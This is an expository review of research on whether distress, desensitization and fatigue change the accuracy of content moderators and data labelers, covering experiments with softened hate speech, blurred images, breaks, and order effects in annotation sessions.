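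Psychologists have long disagreed about the effects of violent media. As Madriaza and colleagues recount, a meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues found that violent video games increase aggression and reduce empathy, while Ferguson's meta-analyses found weak evidence or none. Ferguson attributes the disagreement to publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results but not null ones. Pluta and colleagues cite research in which playing violent games weakened people's physical reactions to real-life violence, and a longitudinal study in which the loss of empathy after playing did not persist. If numbness from labeling wears off in the same way, time away from the work should restore a labeler's reactions.

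### Becoming stricter

Soral and colleagues' students read hate speech while supposedly judging page design, whereas labelers read it to judge the speech itself. In the experiment closest to labeling, people became more willing to delete posts. In that experiment, reported in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to act as moderators. Each saw eight invented social media posts, ranging from moderately discriminatory statements to calls for killing. They rated each post's offensiveness and hatefulness on five-point scales and chose what the platform should do, from nothing to permanently banning the sender.

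People rated the second through eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, yet they were more inclined to delete them. This comparison within a sequence had no control group, so numbness may not be the reason for the lower ratings. People may have rated the first post high because they had nothing to compare it with. In recorded annotation sessions, labelers have applied fewer hate-speech labels late in a batch, which suggests that the rise in deletions may not continue over longer sessions.

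Munzert and colleagues also randomized whether participants answered questions about free speech before or after seeing the posts. Those who had already seen the posts were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. Support for an internet without government censorship was about 4 points lower, but only because of the German participants. These effects are small, and they concern general opinions about free speech, which might shift without changing how a labeler labels content.

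In *Too much of what?*, Meerson, Koban and Matthes (2024) surveyed Austrians aged 16 and over twice in 2023, about two months apart. They asked about incivility (vulgar or harsh language), intolerance (discriminatory or exclusionary statements) and threats. People who encountered such content more often became more likely to intervene by reacting, commenting or sending private messages.

Incivility was the exception. According to a summary by Barr for the University of Vienna, people who encountered it more often were less supportive of moderating it, whereas support for action against intolerance and threats did not fall with exposure. A labeler who changed in this way would let more rudeness through but still catch threats. The dot experiments by Levari and colleagues also suggest that labelers would be more lenient toward rudeness when it is common in their queue.

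A panel survey can show what came first, but it can't rule out other causes. For example, people who enjoy arguing online probably see more hate and answer more of it. Madriaza and colleagues cite research with the opposite finding, that bystanders who often encounter hate become desensitized and intervene less. Intervening also differs from labeling, since someone can reply to a hateful post without thinking it breaks the platform's rules.

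Some of the disagreement may depend on whether people have been targets. *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that victims of online hate were more aware of its social harm and more supportive of regulating it. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* (Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler, 2025) surveyed 602 young players and found that those who were not direct targets of hate speech were more accepting of it. But Munzert and colleagues found that people who reported having been targets were no more likely than others to choose sanctions. If targets do become more alert while others grow numb, one labeler could become stricter and another more lenient while working on the same queue.

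### When a written rule decides

Suppose labelers must remove any post that calls for violence against people because of their sex. One of Munzert and colleagues' invented posts read "Women should be punched in the face." A labeler who has read hundreds of posts like it may feel nothing and rate it as only moderately hateful. The correct label is still "remove", and the labeler can reach it without being upset by checking whether the post calls for violence and whether it does so on the basis of sex.

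The participants in the experiment had no such rule. About 60% of them found the post very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Across all the posts, ratings and decisions were closely related. Participants rated extremely violent posts 42 points higher than moderately discriminatory ones on a 100-point hatefulness scale, and were 55 percentage points more likely to choose a platform sanction for them. But people disagree about how hateful a post must be before a platform should act. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 people, in which more severe posts increased the demand for moderation, but demand remained limited.

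A written policy also matters if exposure changes what people consider normal, because labelers with one have less need to rely on their own sense of what is normal. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart, and found that frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than did people who got their news from traditional media.

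Numbness can still affect the label when the policy depends on degree. If labelers must restrict "graphic" videos or remove "severely" degrading comments, a labeler who finds everything milder will restrict and remove less. Numbness can also affect labels when labelers use their own judgment to fill gaps in a policy. Even under a precise rule, a hurried labeler may rely on a gut reaction and approve whatever doesn't shock them. When an employer asks for the labeler's own opinion or a severity score, any change in the labeler's ratings directly changes the data.

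The effect that Soral and colleagues found cannot be converted into a number of missed posts, because their standard deviations describe how much people differ from one another, while the criterion c is measured against how much the evidence of harm varies from item to item. A lower severity rating is also not always a sign of numbness, since people rate comments as less severe when a tool called HateBuffer softens the wording.

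### Emotional distance as an adaptation

Reacting less to harmful material may help moderators. In two experiments pooled by Madriaza and colleagues, exposure to hate increased depressive symptoms by 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect, although only 187 people took part. A moderator who reacted to the thousandth post as strongly as to the first would struggle to stay in the job. Emotional distance may also improve labels, because someone who can watch a beating calmly has less reason to look away. On this view, employers should worry more about moderators who are still upset every day than about those who react less. This fits Pendse and colleagues' work on red-teamers, which describes desensitization as adaptive.

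A moderator who has stopped reacting may also stop asking who is speaking and why. A slur may be an insult, a quotation in a complaint about racism, or a joke between friends who share the identity it refers to. When magnetic stimulation disrupts the brain region that responded less in Pluta and colleagues' experiment, people become worse at considering intentions in moral judgments of others. A labeler with this problem would still recognize the slur, but might remove the complaint along with the insult and miss a threat phrased as friendly advice. Such errors would lower d′ on items that depend on context, whereas finding everything milder would raise c.

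A scanner study of thirty people is weak support for that chain of reasoning, and Munzert and colleagues' results suggest that untrained judges use little context anyway. The identities of the sender and the target had almost no effect on participants' ratings or choices, and a target's request that the platform act raised support for action by only about 4 points. Trained moderators may rely more on context, because their policies often make exceptions for news, satire and counter-speech, so using less of it could affect their judgments more. Munzert and colleagues' study did not include satire.

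Emotional distance probably helps or harms moderators' judgment depending on what they become distant from. Pluta and colleagues note that sharing someone's feelings and working out what someone thinks rely on separable brain networks, so a moderator could in principle stop being hurt by a victim's pain and still think carefully about what the speaker meant. In their study, however, the response to pain largely remained, while the response linked to understanding other minds weakened. To test whether this happens to labelers, an employer could give new and long-serving moderators the same gold items, some that depend only on wording and others that depend on the speaker's intent. If the long-serving moderators did worse only on the intent items, the worry would be justified, provided that both groups had received the same training and the most upset moderators had not already quit.

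## Experiments that changed what labelers saw or gave them breaks

Comparing new and long-serving moderators can mislead, because those who stay may differ from those who quit. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each labeler sees or how each one spends a break. Most of these experiments tested whether blurred images, softened text or pleasant pictures protect labelers' mood. Many also measured labeling accuracy, because no employer would adopt a tool that ruined it. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether distress causes errors, though the researchers weren't trying to answer that question.

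Softening harmful material may make labelers feel better, but it also gives them less information. Someone who sees a blurred beating may be calmer and judge more carefully, yet be unable to tell whether the victim is a child. So if blurring leaves accuracy unchanged, either distress has no effect on accuracy or the benefit of calm has offset the loss of detail.

### Softened hate speech

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of the same name that alters hateful comments before a moderator reads them. They took 100 comments, half of them hateful, from a dataset of Korean news comments and had 80 people play moderators for a fictional news site. Participants rated how hateful each comment was, from 1 to 5, and chose to delete or keep it. Their average age was 24, and 11 had moderated an online community before.

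Each of four groups had 20 people. The control group saw the original comments, with the target of each comment shaded and the offensive words underlined. In the "hidden target" group, a gray bar covered the target, so a comment that blamed women for Korea's downfall no longer showed whom it blamed. In the "softened wording" group, a language model had replaced the offensive words with milder ones ("downfall" became "embarrassing moment"). The "reveal" group saw both changes but could click to see the original words. The researchers marked and reworded the harmless comments similarly, so nobody could spot the hateful ones by their markings.

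Before and after the task, participants rated six pleasant and six unpleasant feelings. Subtracting the unpleasant total from the pleasant one gives a balance between −24 and 24. In the control group, the balance fell from 12.00 to 1.95 over a task of about 18 minutes, and fatigue rose from 2.60 to 9.05 on a scale from −28 to 54.

The table shows each group's averages. Park and colleagues report accuracy and recall (the share of hateful comments that people deleted). The share of harmless comments deleted follows from those two figures, because exactly half the comments were hateful. For example, the control group's 79% accuracy and 62% recall imply that it wrongly deleted 4% of the harmless comments.

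| Group | Feeling, before → after | Fatigue, before → after | Severity rating of hateful comments | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12.00 → 1.95 | 2.60 → 9.05 | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 79% | 18 |
| Hidden target | 10.65 → 2.70 | 2.25 → 6.20 | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 75% | 18 |
| Softened wording | 10.35 → 0.20 | 2.80 → 8.35 | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 80% | 26 |
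| Reveal | 10.35 → −0.30 | 3.75 → 10.50 | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 79% | 25 |

All three groups that saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe than the control group did, but they felt no better afterward and were no less tired. People spent about 16 seconds per comment with softened wording, compared with 11 for the originals, so the longer exposure may have offset the benefit of milder language. Some also told interviewers that they tried to guess the original insult, which takes effort and brings the insult back to mind.

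The differences in accuracy and recall were not statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.17). Park and colleagues nevertheless report a "slight increase in recall" in the abstract and suggest that uncertainty about the original words made people think more carefully. However, the reveal group deleted more hateful comments than the control group and also about three times as many harmless ones. In signal detection terms, the control group's averages give a sensitivity of about 2.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, against 1.7 and 0.3 in the reveal group. These figures are rough because averaging over very different people distorts them. If the differences are real, recall rose because people in the reveal group were more willing to delete comments, and they were no better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones. One participant in the softened-wording group said that she had often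 imagined the worst version of a comment and deleted it on that basis.

Two of the three groups that rated the comments less severe deleted at least as many of them as the control group, which fits Munzert and colleagues' finding that severity ratings and the wish to delete can move in opposite directions. The third group, which couldn't see whom the comments targeted, gave lower severity ratings and also deleted fewer comments. Its members said that a word like "incompetent" could be fair criticism or an attack depending on whom it described, so at least some of their errors probably came from the missing information.

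One participant in the reveal group found it less stressful not to look at the original words. He clicked to see them only twice and said he often skipped comments with an offensive tone. A distressed labeler would be expected to avoid content this way, but this is one person's account, and others in the group checked nearly every original because they felt responsible for the decision.

### How small an effect HateBuffer could detect

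A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that an experiment will detect four times out of five is approximately

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(2 / n)

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's scores and n is the number of people per group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from an 80% chance of detection. In the control group, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12. With 20 people per group, the formula gives 2.8 × 0.12 × 0.316 ≈ 0.106, and correcting for the small groups raises this to about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Park and colleagues used a stricter threshold when they compared pairs of groups, which raises the figure to 13 or 14 points.

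An employer would care about much smaller differences. A moderator whose accuracy slips from 95% to 90% makes twice as many mistakes. With scores this scattered, an experiment would need about 90 people per group to detect that five-point fall reliably, and about 250 to detect a three-point fall. Differences in recall are even harder to detect because the standard deviation of recall was around 0.27. Only a gap of about 25 points would have shown up reliably. The nine-point gap in recall between the control group and the reveal group could be real, but confirming it would take about 140 people per group.

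The scores varied widely, partly because participants disagreed about what to delete. In the control group, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments and another deleted 98%. Participants had heard a definition of hate speech but had no detailed rulebook like those commercial moderators use, so many of the "errors" may have been differences of opinion about when a comment deserves deletion. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and a study of the same size that used them could probably detect smaller effects.

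The experiment could not have compared distressed labelers with calm ones, even with many more participants, because every group felt much worse by the end. Mood scores fell by about 10 points in three groups and by 8 in the group with hidden targets, which was also the least accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distress were the main cause of errors, but that group also had the least information, and its differences from the others in mood and accuracy may be due to chance.

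No group moderated only harmless comments, so some of the fall in mood may have come from rating 100 items in a row rather than from the hatred in them. The first questionnaire followed a one-minute meditation video, which may have raised the starting scores. The fatigue questionnaire included statements such as "I make more mistakes than usual", so people who felt they were making mistakes scored as more tired, whether or not they were tired.

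### Blurred and gray images

Most of the other experiments altered pictures, because a blur or a gray filter is easy to apply and platforms already use them. In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators controls for blurring images and muting sound. Dang, Riedl and Lease had proposed several kinds of blurring tool in 2018 but did not test them. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested them with crowd workers on Mechanical Turk.

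The workers sorted images into sex and nudity, graphic content, or safe for a general audience. Some saw the images without any blur, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they could not remove. The rest saw a strong blur that they could lift with a slider, by clicking on parts of the image, or by hovering the mouse over them, depending on their group. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with the fixed medium blur than with no blur, and 27 points lower with the fixed strong blur. When workers could lift the blur, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of workers who saw the images clearly. It was almost the same with hovering and 4.5 points lower with the slider. The researchers found no significant differences in speed.

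The evidence on workers' feelings was mixed. Compared with workers who saw clear images, those who hovered reported significantly less emotional exhaustion, and those who used the slider reported significantly more positive feeling. But there were no significant differences in worker comfort or in the balance of feeling, a measure Park and colleagues later used. Clicking seemed to make exhaustion worse. Of the workers who clicked, 51% agreed the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images and 18% of those who hovered. The questions about exhaustion asked how people would feel if moderation were their job, so the answers are partly predictions.

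Workers who saw images under the strong fixed blur were the least likely to expect to feel burned out (16%, against 40% without blur), but they made by far the most errors. The loss of detail easily explains those errors, so they don't show that distress is harmless. The hover tool is more informative because workers could see any part of the image they wanted. They reported less exhaustion than workers without blur but were no more accurate. If exhaustion had been causing errors among workers who saw clear images, relieving it should have raised accuracy a little.

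That inference is weak, though, because each worker judged only nine images, probably too few to tire anyone much or make anyone numb. Das and colleagues had also removed every image that didn't clearly belong to one category, so the task left out the finer judgments, where avoidance should cause the most errors.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tried grayscale and blurring with working moderators in a live review system at Google and measured the moderators before and after. According to Das and colleagues, moderators had more positive feelings when they saw images in gray and still flagged the most violent ones effectively. Blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by hovering over it.

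Researchers who cite the Google experiment disagree about whether it reduced accuracy. Das and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their own finding that a fixed blur makes moderators less accurate, while Park and colleagues cite it as showing that performance did not suffer. The moderators' success with the most violent images doesn't show how well they would do on harder cases. A reviewer can see without color that someone has been shot, but may need color to tell blood from mud or a fresh bruise from a shadow.

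### Video and the trade between mood and accuracy

In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) divided 280 crowd workers into seven groups of 40 and showed them ten car-crash videos. One group watched the original videos, and three watched blurred, gray or cartoon-style versions. Two more got a message before and after the task about how their work would help prevent accidents, one as text and the other as a short video with upbeat music. The last group watched pleasant clips, such as landscapes and baby animals, between the crashes.

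For each crash, the workers reported the weather, the location and the number of cars involved, for a total of 30 answers per person. They also rated ten negative emotions before and after. The table shows how many of the ten rose significantly.

| Group | Negative emotions that rose (of 10) | Correct answers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blurred | 5 | 18.0 |
| Gray | 6 | 21.1 |
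| Motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Motivational videos | 6 | 22.9 |
| Pleasant clips between crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon style | 0 | 13.2 |

The cartoon filter protected people's mood best but lowered their scores the most, to 44% compared with 75% for the original videos. Blurring lowered scores to 60% and barely helped mood. Park and colleagues describe accuracy on the blurred videos as comparable to accuracy on the originals, but with 40 people per group, a 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

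The groups that watched unaltered crash videos are more relevant to the link between distress and error because they all had the same information. The people who read the motivational text ended up worse off on nine of the ten emotions, while those who watched pleasant clips ended up worse off on only one, irritability. Yet the group that read the text scored slightly higher (22.5 against 21.1). If distress had a large effect on accuracy, that group should have scored lower.

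With 40 people per group, however, this experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.4 answers out of 30 (again about 11 percentage points). A smaller effect of distress could easily have gone unnoticed. Counting the emotions that changed significantly is also a crude way to compare groups, since an emotion that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that didn't change. The distress may not have been severe, because Lee and colleagues had chosen collisions between cars in which no person or animal was visibly hurt.

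The scores reflect lapses and how well labelers took in detail, but they would not have shown a change in the criterion for calling a video "graphic." Counting cars has a right answer that doesn't depend on how bad the crash seems, so a labeler who had grown numb could still answer perfectly.

### Pleasant pictures during breaks

Pleasant clips seemed to protect the workers who watched car crashes. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) got the opposite result with 387 crowd workers, nearly all of whom had been moderators on sites such as Facebook and Reddit. The workers screened invented and edited social media posts for racism, sexism and threats, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", another also saw baby animals, and the rest also saw landscapes.

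Among people who had moderated for two years or less, the pictures made no significant difference. Among those with more experience, the groups that saw pictures were almost half a standard deviation more tired than the group that saw only words. They were also more distressed, by 0.64 standard deviations for pictures of baby animals and 0.77 for landscapes. The experienced moderators reported more stress than the less experienced ones, whatever they saw during the breaks.

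Cook and colleagues suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, adding to exhaustion built up over years of caring for others, though they did not measure that exhaustion directly. They also suggest that doing nothing may simply be more restful than looking at anything, but this doesn't explain why newer moderators were unaffected. Contrast could also play a part, if a slur seems worse right after a picture of a kitten.

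The experiment's result is uncertain. Because of an error in the survey, participants picked one of three links with nearly identical titles instead of being assigned at random, and some may have taken part more than once. The researchers measured fatigue and distress only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The two experiments are also less contradictory than they look. The workers in the video experiment did a short task and were not selected for experience as moderators, and Cook's newer moderators weren't harmed by the pictures either. Lee and colleagues also showed the last pleasant clip after the final crash, just before participants rated their emotions, so some of the apparent protection may be the cheering effect of having just watched a baby animal. When they followed nine people through three days of work with either the pleasant clips or the cartoon filter,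 they found no significant changes in participants' daily lives or emotions three weeks later. The participants thought both techniques could help them keep going, but a study of nine people with no comparison group can't show that.

*Awe Versus Aww* reports results only for stress, fatigue and distress, not label quality. The researchers expected cute pictures to make people slower and more careful, and they had decided in advance which posts should be removed, so they could have reported accuracy too. The study also cannot show whether breaks help, because everyone got the same breaks. Its advice that moderators should do as little as possible during breaks concerns mood, not accuracy.

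### Whether rest itself improves labels

In 2015, Dai and colleagues gave some Mechanical Turk workers short entertaining diversions during a long run of ordinary tasks and gave others none. The diversions kept people working longer but did not change the quality of their work. This suggests that employers could offer diversions without losing accuracy, and it is weak evidence against the idea that boredom ruins labels. But the two groups may have differed in who stayed. If workers without diversions quit when they felt their attention slipping, the ones who remained would do work as good as that of the refreshed workers in the other group.

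Laboratory work on attention suggests that very short pauses may help little. In an experiment by Robison and colleagues, ten-second pauses without scores did not stop performance from falling. That experiment involved no upsetting material. Moderators may also need pauses to let distress subside, and ten or thirty seconds is probably too short for that.

In a 1997 study of computer work, Boucsein and Thum recommended a 7.5-minute break after every 50 minutes, based on bodily signs of recovery. Park and colleagues and Cook and colleagues both cite this recommendation. The schedule may make moderators happier, but an employer would have to audit their decisions to learn whether it also improves their labels.

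### A design that could answer the question

The experiments above changed the material while labelers were being scored on it, measured only feelings, or upset everyone equally. A better design would separate the exposure from the test. All labelers would first train on the same written policy and label a set of gold items. The experimenter would then randomly assign half of them to severe material, such as beatings and threats of murder, and half to mild material, such as spam and petty insults. Afterward, everyone would label the same new gold items, hidden among ordinary ones and shown without blur or rewording.

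The two queues should differ only in severity, with the same number and length of items, pace, pay and share of items that break the rules. That share can itself shift labelers' criterion for what counts as a violation. Half of each group could also get regular breaks. If the severe queue caused more errors whether or not people rested, the likely reason would be distress or numbness. If people without breaks made more errors after both queues, the reason would be fatigue.

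The hidden gold items would have to include several kinds. Attentive labelers should get plainly harmful and plainly harmless items right, so mistakes on these would indicate lapses in attention. Borderline items would show whether labelers' threshold for calling content harmful had shifted. Items that depend on the speaker's intent would test the finer distinctions that a numb labeler may no longer make. The experimenter would report missed harm and wrongful flags separately.

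Labelers may still judge the gold items by comparison with the severe ones they have just seen, which could be mistaken for an effect of distress. Spreading the gold items over the following hours and days would help, since a shift caused by comparison should fade. Distress can also fade, so a brief shift would be ambiguous, but one that lasted for days would be hard to explain by comparison alone.

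A third group could watch the severe videos through the cartoon filter. Only their labels on the unaltered gold videos would count, so mistakes on the cartoons wouldn't matter. If this group stayed calm and later did better than the group that had seen the same events in full, distress would be a more plausible cause of the difference. But the filter may also make the events look less severe, which would weaken the comparison effect along with the distress.

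Each labeler has to label enough gold items that chance doesn't swamp the scores. On 100 items, the score of a labeler who is right 90% of the time varies by about three percentage points by chance (√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03). On 20 items it varies by nearly seven. Gold items labeled before the exposure also reduce the number of labelers needed. If labelers' scores before and after the exposure had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score would cut that number by about half, because the remaining variance is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the original. Detecting a three-point fall in accuracy would then take about 130 labelers per group instead of 250.

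An ethics board might refuse to let researchers show murders to people who would otherwise never see them. A platform could avoid this problem by studying moderators who already handle such material and randomizing which week each one gets the severe queue. Nobody would see more than usual, and each moderator would serve as their own comparison. But a few weeks in a different queue can't undo years of exposure, so this design would measure the effect of recent exposure and miss any numbness that had already developed.

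Some labelers would ask to leave the severe queue, and the experimenter should let them. But they would still need to label the hidden gold items, and their scores should count toward the group they were randomly assigned to. If the results left out the most upset people, the severe queue would look less harmful than it is.

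## Signs of fatigue in recorded annotation sessions

Without such an experiment, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from datasets that recorded the order or time of each label. If labelers tire, their later labels should differ from their earlier ones, and researchers can check this without showing anyone more harmful content. But nobody randomly assigned these labelers to be tired or upset, so their labels may have changed over a session for other reasons.

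### Fewer flags by the fiftieth tweet

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analyzed labels from 908 U.S. members of the online panel Prolific. Each person read a batch of 50 tweets and decided whether each one contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labeled each of the 60 batches (3,000 tweets in total), which gave 44,550 usable answers to each question.

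The researchers had sorted the tweets into batches at random and shuffled each batch, so early and late tweets should have been equally hateful on average. Yet people labeled fewer tweets hateful or offensive as they went along. The share labeled hate speech started at roughly 31% and fell by about 0.06 percentage points with each tweet, or about 2.8 points by the fiftieth. The share labeled offensive started at roughly 59% and fell by about 0.09 points with each tweet, or about 4.5 points by the fiftieth. Relative to their starting shares, both labels declined by a similar proportion, between 7% and 9%.

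The task came in five formats. One put both questions on a single screen. Two used two screens per tweet, with one question or the other first. The other two asked one question about all 50 tweets and then the other question about the same 50, in either order. The rate of flagging fell in every format for both questions, but only five of the ten declines were statistically significant. For hate speech, those were in the two formats that asked about offensive language first. For offensive language, they were in the three formats in which people answered both questions about a tweet before moving to the next. Beck and colleagues found no mechanism that explains this pattern, and the ten results may be noisy measurements of one small decline.

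The formats with two passes allow a rough check on fatigue, because some people answered a given question in the first pass and others answered it in the second. According to the fitted lines, halfway through the batch people called about 59% of tweets offensive when they answered that question in the first pass and 54% when they answered it in the second. For hate speech the figures were 33% and 32%. The lower second-pass figures are consistent with fatigue, but by then people had read every tweet once and answered a related question about it, which could also have changed their answers.

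The decline in hate-speech labels over 50 tweets is small compared with the effect of question order. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. That gap of 7.3 points is more than twice the decline.

### A shift in labels, with no right answers to compare

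Beck and colleagues had no gold answers to score the labels against, so the decline doesn't show that people made more mistakes. The later labels could be worse because people became careless, or better because people flagged too much at first and then learned to save "hate speech" for serious cases. Beck and colleagues mention this kind of learning as a possibility.

A second problem is that all 15 people who labeled a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so each position in the sequence had only 60 different tweets, one from each batch. If the tweets near the end happened to be slightly milder, people would flag fewer of them even if nobody's judgment had changed. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits their conclusions and that failed randomization might explain the decline.

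It is possible to estimate how much this matters. The published standard errors (0.00015 for hate speech and 0.00016 for offensive language) are about what one gets by treating all 44,550 answers as independent. But people who read the same tweet tend to agree about it, so 15 answers about one tweet carry less information than answers about 15 tweets. The standard error should grow by a factor of about

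√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of people who labeled each tweet (15) and ρ is the correlation between two people's labels of the same tweet, which is roughly the same quantity as kappa. At the kappa of 0.20 that Röttger and colleagues' opinion group reached, the standard error nearly doubles, and the decline in hate-speech labels (0.00057 per tweet) sits right at the edge of statistical significance. The decline in offensive-language labels would remain significant until ρ reached about 0.5.

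The fall in offensive-language labels is fairly solid, but the fall in hate-speech labels could be partly due to the order in which the tweets happened to be shuffled. Because all five formats used the same tweets in the same positions, the fact that the rate fell in every format is weaker evidence than it seems. Shuffling the tweets separately for each person would have avoided this problem with almost no extra effort.

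### Fatigue, numbing and contrast

If people's judgments did change, Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom could have been the main causes. A tired labeler might click "no" to save effort. If people did this on about 8% of tweets by the end of the batch, both labels would become about 8% rarer, which is close to what happened. But the numbers would be nearly the same if labelers instead became slightly stricter about what counts as hateful or offensive, raising the criterion c by about 0.1.

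Numbing could also explain the decline. After reading dozens of slurs, people may find the next one less shocking, as the students in Soral and colleagues' experiment seemed to. Contrast between items is another possible explanation. More than half of these tweets struck people as offensive, so a merely rude tweet may have looked mild next to the ones before it. Levari and colleagues found a similar shift when they made blue dots more common.

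*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that the previous item influenced the next label. This influence could make the next label either more or less similar to the last one.

The three explanations imply different patterns over time. Contrast should have most of its effect early, while people are learning what the tweets are like, and then level off. Fatigue should keep growing and ease after a break. Numbing should outlast a short break. Fitting a straight line across 50 tweets can't distinguish these patterns. Beck and colleagues found that people who clicked through 50 screens declined about as much as people who clicked through 100, so the number of tweets seems to matter more than the amount of clicking, which is compatible with all three explanations.

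The decline can't continue at the measured rate through a full working day, because people would stop finding any hate speech after about 550 tweets. It must level off or reset at some point. Labelers often do far more than 550 tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes labelers who worked through chunks of 2,500, each with four planted examples as attention checks. A labeler who missed them had to redo the chunk. Four checks can catch someone who has stopped reading, but they are far too few to measure a decline of a few points.

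### Falling agreement among three students

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded a much larger change over a longer period. Three university students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. They marked the sentiment of each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After two rounds of training, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May, and the software logged the time of every label.

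Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this version of kappa sets chance agreement at 20%, so pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. The sharpest drop came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The overall kappa of 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention, doesn't show this decline.

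The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear in two students and weaker in the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues read the longer runs as a sign of labeling on autopilot.

Labeling speed was a poor guide to agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. The students spent almost exactly as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. Tweet length also made little difference to agreement.

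What did predict agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labeled a tweet at the same time had similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also compared the labeling dates with the university calendar and found that the fifth batch fell at the end of a term, when students have many tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. By the seventh batch, an average of more than 20 days passed between the first and last label of a tweet.

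Another reading is that the early labels were not independent. Three people who each spend 10 or 20 seconds on a tweet can't all label the same one within a minute, 901 times, unless they work through the batch in step. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students at the same university could have sat together and talked, though nothing in the study shows that they did. Still, a kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high when the line between "negative" and "neutral" was often unclear. Agreement dropped to 0.80 as soon as the gap exceeded a minute, and was no lower when the gap was several hours. Energy and interpretation shouldn't change that abruptly, although only 120 tweets fell in the 1-to-60-minute group.

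If the students did confer early on, the 0.92 was too high and the later scores are closer to their real level of agreement. The 2,148 tweets with gaps of more than a day would fill over four of the seven batches, and the long gaps came mostly in the later ones. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the gap from that of anything else that changed between March and May, including tiredness, coursework and the end of any conferring. A fairer test would compare early and late batches using only the tweets with gaps of more than a day. If agreement still fell, conferring could not be the whole explanation.

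The longer runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. If labels followed one another at random in the proportions of the finished dataset (42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive), the average run would be about 1.6 labels. The students' averages started a little below that and ended a little above it. A batch with hardly any positive tweets would raise the average toward 2 even for a careful labeler. But all three students labeled the same tweets, so the content alone can't easily explain why runs lengthened more clearly for two of them than for the third.

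Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that labelers finish each batch within about 48 hours of one another, or label together in live sessions. This could improve the labels if tiredness or changing interpretations lowered agreement, but if agreement was higher because labelers conferred, it would raise the agreement score without making the labels more accurate. Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend having labelers redo a few training items at the start of each batch, which would help in either case.

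Abdulmumin and colleagues mention that agreement also fell from batch to batch in an earlier sentiment dataset in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and that nobody investigated why. But none of this work dealt specifically with harmful material, so it can't show the effects of distress.

### Workers who stayed accurate for months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found little fatigue among Mechanical Turk workers, though they had expected it. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were right. The data covered three to nine months, and the busiest 1% of description writers did the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

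Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so a drift that everyone shared would not show up. To test the votes, they sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

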